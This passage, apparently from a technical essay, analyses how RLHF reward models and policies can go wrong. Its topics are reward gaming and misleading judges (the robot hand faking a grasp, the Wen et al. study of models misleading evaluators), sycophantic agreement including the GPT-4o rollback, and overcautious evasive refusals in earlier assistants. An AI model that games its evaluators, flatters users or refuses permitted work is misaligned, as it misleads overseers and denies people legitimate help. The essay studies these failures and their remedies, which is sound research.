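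One of their examples shows that both can arise from the same task. An assistant can try to install a software package, and the judge reads only the log. A failed attempt prints an error, but a successful one prints nothing unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log that the judge dislikes reading. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time, success is worth 5, or 4 with the long log, and failing or not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the judge assigns probability p to the installation having succeeded.

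| Action | Average true reward | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2.5 | 2.5·p |
| Install with the long log | 2 | 2 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 5·p |

When p is below 0.4, the long log has the highest rating, which is overjustification. When p is above 0.4, skipping has the highest rating, which is deceptive inflation. The best action never has the highest rating, however much the judge trusts an empty log.

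OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The post presents the method of Christiano and colleagues, in which people compare short video clips throughout training and the reward model keeps learning from their choices.

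Collecting labels throughout training solved a different problem. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, a policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Fresh labels can correct a reward model that has learned the judges' preferences incorrectly, but they couldn't correct the robot hand's behavior because the judges couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI fixed that problem by adding lines to the video that made depth easier to estimate.

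### Correct answers and convincing ones

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the largest experiment on this problem with human judges. The researchers trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for competition-style problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare the judges' approvals with those answers.

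For the reading task, the researchers trained against two reward models in turn, one fitted to people's evaluations of similar arguments and one fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study checked programs with a few simple tests. This reward's correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation among the judges' verdicts (0.63).

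The researchers then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students evaluate answers written before and after training, using 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten, and neither group knew which policy had written each answer. Correctness barely changed after training, but the judges approved more answers and made more mistakes in their evaluations.

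| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, so changes in how often the policies were right don't affect it. Less effort doesn't explain the results either, because the readers used the full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540).

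However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy saw a passage cut so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. Wen's team told them that it had limited the reward models' information on purpose, because human judges in earlier work also hadn't seen the whole text, but the team's paper doesn't mention this.

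Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. When they went back to cutting the passages for the policy and hiding them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. Their computing budget covered only this one setting, and they did not repeat the human evaluations.

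Their result changes what the reading experiment shows. A reward model without the passage has the missing-input problem from the previous section, which could arise even with perfect judges. People with the passage in front of them did accept about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, but this doesn't show that a properly built training loop would produce such answers. The programming result is less affected. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that experiment. Both studies trained against a fixed reward, so neither measured what happens when developers refit a reward model to the misled judges' labels.

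### Agreement with the user

People may also prefer answers that agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study assistants that endorse a user's false belief. They assume unlimited labels and a reward model that can assign any value, which removes every source of error except the judges' preferences.

Possible answers to a prompt that contains a false belief fall into two groups, those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only comparisons between the two groups can move one group's scores relative to the other's. For each pair with one answer from each group, consider the log-odds that the judges prefer the agreeing answer. If the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when the average of these log-odds over all such pairs is positive.

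The average log-odds can favor the correction even when agreeing answers usually beat it. Suppose nine agreeing answers each beat the correction 60% of the time, and a tenth, which is offensive, beats it 1% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so their average is negative.

Shapira and colleagues also work out how far training shifts the policy. If the reference policy agrees with probability p₁ and corrects with probability p₀, the probability of agreeing changes by

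p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. The same formula works for any fault. For the two programs it gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (7.39 − 1) / 4.19 = 0.38, which is the rise from 50% to 88%. Shapira and colleagues infer that training has almost no effect if the reference policy is confident, since p₁·p₀ is then close to zero. That holds only if the scores are moderate compared with β. In the council-vote example, the invented figure started at 1% and rose to 61%.

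To measure how often reward models favour agreeing with a user over correcting them, researchers generated 64 answers of each kind to a set of factual questions in which the user suggests something false or disputes the assistant's first answer. Publicly available reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of them. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Nobody collected the judges' choices on these answers, so we can't tell whether the higher scores for agreement reflect the judges' preferences or errors in fitting the reward models.

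OpenAI had this problem with a released product in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

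The users who tried the model before release may have shared the bias of the people whose ratings trained it, in which case their approval couldn't reveal the problem. They were also judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because people who hold a false belief will tend to prefer answers that share it, but they have not tested the conjecture. OpenAI's account can't isolate the effect of user feedback either, because the update combined several changes. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift, because it can favour more agreeable answers.

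### Better-informed judges

Developers could respond by helping judges notice more faults. In the two-program example, an aid that raised the detection rate above 38% would reverse the ranking. For the faulty program to make up less than 10% of the policy's answers, the judge would have to notice the crashes 79% of the time. A developer could also pay for thorough checks on a small sample and fit the reward model to those alone. Twenty-five careful comparisons would almost always rank the two programs correctly, but careless comparisons would not, however many the developer collected.

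There is little evidence on how well actual aids work. The depth lines fixed the robot hand's behavior, but OpenAI reports no measurements. Wen and colleagues' readers could consult the passage, and their programmers could run the code and write their own tests, yet both groups made more mistakes after the model was trained. The study had no comparison group without these resources, so it doesn't show how much they helped. It also didn't vary the time limit. Wen and colleagues suggest other aids, including critiques written by a language model, debates between models and automatically generated tests, but they tested none of them. They note that most research on such aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

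Developers could instead leave the judge's view as it is and correct for it when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases, including versions of the installation task, with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training led to a suboptimal action in all four cases, and the corrected version led to the best action in three. In the fourth, two different outcomes looked identical to the judge, so no method could have recovered more than a weighted average of their values from the labels. One of the three successes had the same problem, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. With real people, a developer would first have to estimate what each judge believes. Small errors in that estimate do little harm, but only if the labels would determine the true reward given an exact estimate.

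Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the two-program example, the equivalent penalty on the faulty program is 1, which cancels the judge's preference and returns the policy to producing that program 50% of the time. The best policy produces it only 2% of the time, so the penalty stops training from making the policy worse but doesn't teach it to avoid crashes. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect the fault. Shapira and colleagues did not test it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

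### Checking outcomes

For some tasks, developers can replace the judge's opinion with a direct check of the result. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with correctness as the reward and evaluated the new policies on 160 of the original questions. Correctness rose on both tasks, while the judges' approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted increased much less than under the original rewards.

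However, the check has to be thorough. The original programming reward also checked outcomes, but it used only the two simplest tests, while a fully correct program had to pass every test for the problem, 34 on average. Training on two tests made the judges more likely to accept wrong programs, as training on a careless judge's labels might.

A check also improves only what it measures. On the reading task, the check covered the chosen option but not the argument for it. The policy chose the right option more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many judges said they were unsure whether the answer was correct.

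## Policies that narrow to answers that are easy to judge

Even a judge who checks everything and prefers better answers can only label the answers that the policy writes. If those answers become less varied, the reward model's loss can change even though it has learned nothing. The loss rises if the policy starts writing near-identical answers, because the judge has to pick between them at random. It falls if the policy moves towards answers that judges agree on. Neither change shows whether the answers have become better or worse.

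### One calibration, three losses

If a share p of judges prefer the first answer in a pair, the lowest log loss that any predictor can reach on that pair is its label entropy:

H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

A reward model reaches this minimum by predicting exactly p. In each row of the table, the judges split in the same proportion on every pair, and the reward model predicts that proportion correctly.

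| Judges' split | Log loss | Choices predicted correctly | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.693 | 50% | 0 |
| 60–40 | 0.673 | 60% | 0 |
| 95–5 | 0.199 | 95% | 0 |

The reward model is perfectly calibrated in all three rows, and no other reward model could do better on any of them. But the one in the last row looks far more accurate when judged by log loss or by the share of correct predictions. A policy that moves from 60–40 pairs to 95–5 pairs lowers the loss by 0.47, and a developer who tracks only the loss would mistake this for progress in reward modelling.

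None of these numbers depends on true reward. Judges may split 50–50 between two excellent summaries of the council vote, or between two copies of the same invented figure. They may split 95–5 between a sound summary and gibberish. They might split 60–40 between two careful analyses of a hard legal question, and those analyses might still be more useful than anything else the assistant writes.

### When a method favours easy data

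Ordinary refitting doesn't favour easy data. It looks for the reward model with the lowest loss on answers that the policy has already written, so no candidate can gain by changing those answers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make this explicit by splitting a model's performative risk in two. If r replaces a deployed model s, then

Risk(r, D(r)) = Risk(r, D(s)) + [Risk(r, D(r)) − Risk(r, D(s))]

Refitting minimises the first term on the right and not the bracket, which is the change in loss caused by the change in data. A method that minimises the whole left-hand side can also lower it by making the bracket negative.

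Suppose a user asks whether a contract clause is enforceable, and the assistant can either analyse the clause or refuse. The judge compares each reply with a lawyer's fixed answer, which has a score of 0 and is never written by the policy. The analysis beats the lawyer's answer 60% of the time and the refusal beats it 5% of the time. The reference policy gives each reply half the time, and β is 0.5.

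| | Correct reward model | Reward model that underrates the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the analysis | 0.41 | −10 |
| Score of the refusal | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Share of refusals | 0.1% | Over 99.9999% |
| Performative risk | 0.672 | 0.199 |

The reward model on the right is wrong about the analysis, but the policy writes so few analyses that the error hardly affects the loss. It correctly scores the refusal, which judges reliably dislike. A developer who chose the reward model with the lower performative risk would get an assistant that nearly always refuses. Ordinary refitting would never move from the left-hand column to the right-hand one, because scoring the analysis at −10 would greatly increase the loss on the left-hand column's data.

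Whether a learning algorithm takes such an opportunity depends on more than its loss function. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose outputs change their own future data. It calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve measured performance. The incentive is revealed if training would lead the learner to that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise.

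In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an average squared error of 2 per step, while always guessing just above 0.5 for the second number gives about 1.25. Guessing zero is stable, but the other strategy has lower performative risk even though it predicts the second number less accurately.

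Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent kept guessing close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this addition, learners often guessed above 0.5, especially in large populations. Each learner still trained only on its current error, but one that happened to make its own data easier scored better and was more likely to be copied.

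This can also happen without an outer loop of this kind. In a second test, cooperating loses half a point now and earns one point at the next step. The training objective includes only the current reward, so the learner should never cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its previous action usually matched its current one, so its estimates for cooperation included rewards that earlier cooperation had earned.

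Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which article each user will click. Recommendations change users' interests, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Population-based training raised accuracy faster and also sped up the changes in who used the recommender and what interested them. Because the simulation makes drift possible by design, it shows that the choice of algorithm can increase drift but doesn't measure how much drift real recommenders cause. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own effects, largely solved the problem in the two small tests but not in the recommender.

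RLHF developers could create a similar outer loop by hand. If a team runs twenty pipelines and keeps the one whose reward model best predicts fresh labels on its own policy's answers, the team will tend to select a policy whose answers are easy to judge, even though every pipeline refits its reward model in the ordinary way.

### Methods that differentiate through the policy

Some methods train the reward model in a way that accounts for how the data changes in response to it. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The inner problem trains a policy on a given reward model. The outer problem chooses the reward model whose predictions have the highest log-likelihood on comparisons of that policy's behaviour. Gauthier and colleagues note that this is the reverse of the game in which the policy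 leads and the reward model follows.

The outer objective is exactly minus the performative risk. Its gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters, leaving out an optional regularisation term, is

average of (log-likelihood × gradient of log π) + average of (gradient of log-likelihood)

where π is the probability with which the policy produces the pair. The second average is what ordinary refitting follows. The first one favours changes to the reward model that make the policy produce predictable pairs more often. PARL includes it because earlier methods ignored that the data depend on the reward model, but it also creates the incentive that Krueger and colleagues describe.

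The form of this incentive depends on what the judge compares. In the contract example, one answer in every pair was fixed, and the refusal made every comparison easy. PARL instead compares two samples from the same policy. If the samples are identical, the judge picks at random and the loss is 0.693, so the judge's choices are hard to predict when the policy is narrow. Suppose there are only two possible answers, with true rewards of 0 and 1, a reference policy that gives each half the time, and a β of 0.5.

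| | Correct reward model | Reward model with the lowest performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 1 | 0.57 |
| Share of the better answer | 88% | 76% |
| Pairs of identical answers | 79% | 63% |
| Performative risk | 0.670 | 0.660 |

Understating the gap makes the reward model less accurate on mixed pairs but also makes those pairs more common, and the second effect is larger. The policy therefore keeps writing the worse answer more often than it should. This example meets every condition of the earlier proof, so the stable reward model, unlike the performatively optimal one, leads to the best penalised policy.

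The experiments with PARL show no such harm. The researchers trained simulated robots to walk, open doors and press buttons, using simulated judges whose choices followed the true reward except for some mistakes added on purpose. Their method earned nearly as much true reward as training directly on the true reward, and needed up to 63% fewer samples than the methods it was compared with. These tasks don't include answers that careful judges would disagree about, so they are a weak test of the incentive.

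*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the bilevel problem for language models. As in DPO, the policy supplies the scores, so only the policy has to be optimised, with a single objective. The gradient again has an extra term, which Ding and colleagues expect to favour pairs that are "as diverse as possible". *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the same kind of gradient for ranked lists. Its extra term multiplies each list's loss by the gradient of its answers' log-probabilities, so minimising the objective most strongly lowers the probability of answers in lists that are difficult to predict.

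The table supports Ding and colleagues' reading about collapse, since identical answers raise the loss. But only differences in quality lower it. Two equally good answers in different styles split the judges 50–50, just as two copies of one answer do, so the loss doesn't favor keeping both styles over repeating one answer.

After Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, was trained with DPO, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's preferred answers in 39.1% of comparisons. Two versions of SAIL with the extra gradient term reached 50.4% and 47.2%. In tests on a smaller model, the researchers drew only a small share of the training pairs from the current policy, and a share above 0.3 could make training unstable for the version that reached 50.4% on Llama-3 8B. Win rates don't show whether the policy's answers became more varied.

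In that version, the labels on new pairs came partly from the policy's own implied preferences. With only such labels, the objective would equal the negative average entropy of the policy's predictions. The policy could then improve its score by becoming more confident, whether or not it was right. Ding and colleagues limit this by mixing in preference estimates from the original human-labelled data.

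*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later proved that the SAIL objective is shaped like a single hill near the starting policy, as long as β times the distance from that policy in parameter space stays below about 0.174. The proof doesn't rule out other shapes further away. To address this, the paper adds a second penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which reverses the usual order of the two policies.

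The order of the two policies in the KL penalty matters for answers that the trained policy drops. Suppose the reference policy π₀ gives an answer 1% of the time and training cuts this to one in a billion, while all other answers keep their relative shares. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), is then only 0.01. The reversed penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is 0.15, and it grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero. If policies are log-linear in fixed features and stay within a bounded region, training with enough weight on the reversed penalty provably reaches the maximum of the new objective. The theorem does not cover true reward at that maximum.

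### Answers that judges can check quickly

Human judges can also cause a policy to narrow. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, collecting new labels as the policy changed. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the text and skipped irrelevant openings. Human labellers rated these summaries very highly, but the researchers suspected the labellers were relying on simple heuristics. A copied sentence is easier to check than a paraphrase that combines three paragraphs, which requires a careful reading of all of them.

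This kind of narrowing doesn't necessarily lower the reward model's loss. A copied extract easily beats a paraphrase with a visible mistake, so the reward model learns to score copying highly. Once the policy copies in nearly every summary, the judge must choose between two accurate extracts, and the label entropy may be higher than before.

Refusals are even quicker to check, because a judge can see at once that "I can't help with that" does no harm but has to read a substantive reply closely to be sure. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported that Anthropic's earlier assistants, trained through repeated rounds of human feedback, often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, they could also keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The researchers attributed this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive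 replies to harmful requests.

The regret in such cases depends on the request. A refusal may be the best reply to someone who wants to build a weapon but a poor one to someone who wants to know how a controversial law works. If the reward model learns mainly that refusals are safe, the policy learns to refuse both. The later assistants learned to engage with harmful requests by explaining their objections, so safety did not require the judges to prefer evasive replies.

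### How policy training reduces variety

Training on a fixed reward model can also make answers more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF generalised better to inputs unlike the training data, but its outputs were much less diverse by several measures.

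Some of this is the purpose of training, which should make bad answers rarer. The KL-penalised objective gives no reason to choose among equally good ones. In its exact solution, the odds between two answers are

π(y) / π(z) = (π₀(y) / π₀(z)) · exp((r(y) − r(z)) / β)

If y and z have equal scores, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy. Variety among good answers disappears only if their scores differ or if training departs from the exact solution.

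Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that the scores do differ, because people prefer familiar-sounding text. They call this typicality bias, and they found it in a preference dataset even among pairs of equally correct answers. They model it by adding α·log π₀(y) to the true reward, where π₀(y) stands for how typical the text is. Substituting this into the exact solution gives

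π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r*(y) / β)

The power 1 + α/β magnifies every difference in the reference policy. Suppose a user asks for a joke, three jokes are equally good, and α is 0.5. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Trained policy at β = 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| Trained policy at β = 0.1 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |

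Judges with this bias prefer joke A to joke B in only 56% of comparisons, which is close to a coin flip (the pair's label entropy is 0.685). Yet at β = 0.1 the policy produces joke A more than twenty times as often as joke B. Perfect calibration doesn't prevent this, since the reward model has correctly learned the judges' small preference.

### When agreement is the reward

Narrowing is most direct when developers reward agreement itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) uses a mild version of this to refresh the reward model without new human labels. The method samples ten answers to each instruction, groups those with the same meaning, and keeps only instructions where the largest group holds more than a chosen share of the answers. It then labels an answer from the largest group as preferred and one from the other groups as rejected.

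This method therefore favours confident cases in two ways. It skips instructions on which the policy's answers disagree, and on the rest it always labels the majority answer as better. If the policy usually gives the same wrong answer, the new labels will teach the reward model to prefer it.

The method still beat standard PPO in the experiments, where human judges preferred its answers to those of a fixed reference model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for PPO. But a second version, which used the policy's answers only to improve the reward model's internal representations and created no majority labels, reached 56.5%. So majority labels account for at most a small part of the gain. The procedure ran only once and kept 10,000 human-labelled comparisons in the training data, which limits how much the policy's own majority could influence the reward model.

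In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, without giving it solutions or other outside labels. The model wrote 32 attempts at each problem, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The current policy's majority vote replaces a separate reward model, so the standard for reward changes as the policy changes.

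At first this worked very well. Average accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems peaked at about double the starting model's. On two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched that of training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers continued to improve. The self-assigned reward jumped as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem.

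*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that training on majority votes drives the probability of the most likely answer to a problem towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. This explains the initial rise in accuracy. Suppose the model solves one problem 40% of the time and gives its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, and these rates are reversed on a second problem. Its average accuracy is 35%. If the probability of the most likely answer reaches 1 on both problems, the model always solves the first and never the second, so its average accuracy rises to 50%.

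This calculation predicts that accuracy will level off at the share of problems where the starting model's most common answer is correct. It doesn't predict the collapse, which depends on one network answering all the problems. Giving the same answer everywhere earns that network the maximum reward on every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal for their objective, so the network may well learn it after enough training if it is easier to learn than mathematics.

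Once every attempt ends in the same answer, anyone can predict perfectly whether an attempt will match the majority. The log loss of those predictions is zero, but the policy's accuracy on the problems is close to zero.

The damage may be confined to the final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that collapsed under majority voting on mathematics did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, and that their reasoning stayed largely intact up to the wrong final answer. Rewarding the model's own certainty, or low entropy in its choice of words, did more harm. These rewards concentrated probability on a small set of words, and performance fell on other tasks too. Majority voting can also destroy the reasoning, as shown by the random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

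Not every model makes the early gains. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that rewards derived from a model's own outputs improved Qwen models' performance on new mathematics and science problems, but not that of a Llama base model. The Llama model did improve after the researchers trained it on more mathematical text and on explicit reasoning steps.

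Stopping training early preserves the gains, but knowing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers. Other remedies make false consensus harder to reach. Co-rewarding requires agreement across differently worded versions of a question, and TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers seem to be dropping out of the vote. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that TTRL-Guard reduces the problem but that its reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

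### When narrowing costs something

An answer can be better because it is easy to check. A user who can follow each step of a calculation can catch mistakes and learn the method. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer to grade-school maths problems, and its solutions became harder for people with limited time to check. They then trained it to convince a smaller model with correct solutions, while another model tried to convince the same small model with wrong ones. People became better at judging the resulting solutions, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone.

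Whether a clearer answer is worth some loss of accuracy depends on the use. A student may want the clearer solution, while an engineer with an automatic checker would prefer the model that is right more often. If the designers also value checkability, moving towards checkable answers can raise the true reward, as long as the gain in clarity outweighs the loss in accuracy.

Whether less variety is a loss also depends on how many answers each user sees. Suppose 60% of users want a brief answer and 40% want a detailed one, and the assistant can't tell them apart. An assistant that always answers briefly satisfies 60% of them, while one that mixes the two styles in proportion to its users satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Narrowing to the majority's preference is therefore the better policy when each user gets one answer. If the assistant shows two drafts, however, a narrow policy still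 satisfies 60%, while one draft of each kind satisfies everyone. Brainstorming and fiction are like the second case, because their value lies in the whole set of answers.

More varied outputs do not guarantee better learning either. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama models kept more diverse outputs than Qwen models throughout training but improved less on new problems. Whether a model's reasoning steps supported its final answer before training predicted improvement better than diversity did.

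Narrowing therefore lowers true reward when the answers that disappear were better, by the designers' standard, than those that replace them. It can also remove evidence needed to refit the reward model later. A newly hired judge who reads the whole article might prefer paraphrases, but if the summariser nearly always copies, the reward model would have few comparisons between paraphrases and copied text from which to learn that preference.

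## Testing a stable reward model for a hidden gap in policy quality

Once a retraining loop has settled, its developers need to find out whether the policy is good or just stuck. The first check uses the definition of stability from Perdomo and colleagues. The developers sample new pairs of answers from the current policy, ask the judge to label them, fit a new reward model to half of the labels, and compare the old and new models on the other half. The old model passes if the new one predicts the held-out labels no better.

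The check catches overrated answers, such as the invented figure in the council-vote example. After round 1, the reward model's log loss on fresh pairs is 1.30, and refitting lowers it to 0.56. The check misses all the other failures, as the earlier examples show.

| Failure | Example | Gain from refitting | Average true reward | Same, best penalised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | Three answers, β = 0.1 | None on 5,000 pairs | 2.0 | 5.0 |
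| Reward model too simple | One fixed score per figure | None | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Biased judge | The program that crashes | None | −1.76 | −0.04 |
| Narrow policy | Refusing to analyse a contract clause | None on 5,000 pairs | −2.94 | 0.40 |

In the three-answer and contract examples, 5,000 fresh pairs almost certainly don't include the better answer. (The contract row treats the judge's preferences as correct.) No other way of assigning one score to each figure would predict the judge better, and the reward model for the two programs already predicts the judge perfectly.

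### Four rounds with a simulated judge

To measure the gap, researchers need a true reward that they can compute. Wolf and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, both to label all the comparisons and to score the finished policies. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the labels had 70 or 160 million.

The researchers ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration. In each round, the policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it, scoring the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

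The most reliable configuration pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy each time from the same supervised model. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold scores shrank from round to round. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small gap remained after four. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that distance, even when the reward model was trained on only part of the data.

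Policies that restarted each round improved every time. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, with the comparisons combined in the same way, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning that after so much training the policy's answers varied too little for further training to improve them. Policies that started each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy improved on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

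One configuration comes close to the definition of performative stability because it restarted the policy each round and trained the reward model only on the latest comparisons. In the last round, its reward model had a consistently low discrepancy from the gold model. Yet its policies earned less gold reward than those trained with the pooled data, particularly between 50 and 200 nats from the starting policy. At first sight, this seems to be a case of a reward model that is accurate on its own policy's answers but leads to a worse policy.

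However, the discrepancy measure is not a measure of accuracy. Wolf and colleagues rescaled both models' scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then compared the two sets of scores using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 · average of k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are gold scores, b and b′ are the trained reward model's scores, and k is near 1 for two similar scores and near 0 for distant ones. The formula compares the distributions of the two sets of scores, not the scores of individual answers. Suppose a policy gives the vote count and the invented figure equally often, and a reward model swaps their scores. The two distributions are then identical, so the MMD is zero even though the reward model scores the wrong summary higher.

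The pooled reward model also had four times as many comparisons by the last round. A third configuration separates the effect of quantity from that of variety by sampling from all rounds while using no more comparisons than the latest batch. It did slightly better than the latest data alone and worse than the full pool, so most of the pool's advantage probably came from having more labels and only a little from keeping old answers. Even that small difference is uncertain, since the latest-data configuration had only four seeds. Four rounds also don't establish that any of these reward models had become stable. Overall, the result is only weak evidence for a hidden gap.

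The experiment also can't reveal a biased judge. The gold model defines the true reward, so its labels are correct by definition. If it were biased toward long answers or confident mistakes, the policy would get a higher gold score for producing them.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Other researchers have compared the accuracy of many reward models with the quality of the policies they produce. Developers had already noticed that the two can diverge. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that in repeated experiments, a higher score on reward-model benchmarks did not necessarily lead to a better trained model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, scores on the benchmark RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

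In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models trained for different numbers of steps to score relevance, factuality and completeness. The factuality models, for example, were between 64% and 77% accurate on a fixed test set. They suggested that highly accurate reward models lead the policy to overfit.

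But the researchers used three other reward models to decide which policies were best, and these were only 70–78% accurate, about the same as the best of the reward models under study. Some policies may have scored well by exploiting these models' mistakes. The researchers also selected the best results from many training runs, which favours lucky runs. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the paradox is real, although it may be.

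A clearer reason why accuracy isn't enough is that training is slow when the reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves this using V, the variance of the reward model's scores across the initial policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), so if V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Since V depends on the policy, a reward model that works well for one policy can train another very slowly.

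To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with six reward models. They made one of the six by taking the model that served as the true reward and shrinking the gaps between its scores without changing their order. This reward model was perfectly accurate, but it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from an existing dataset.

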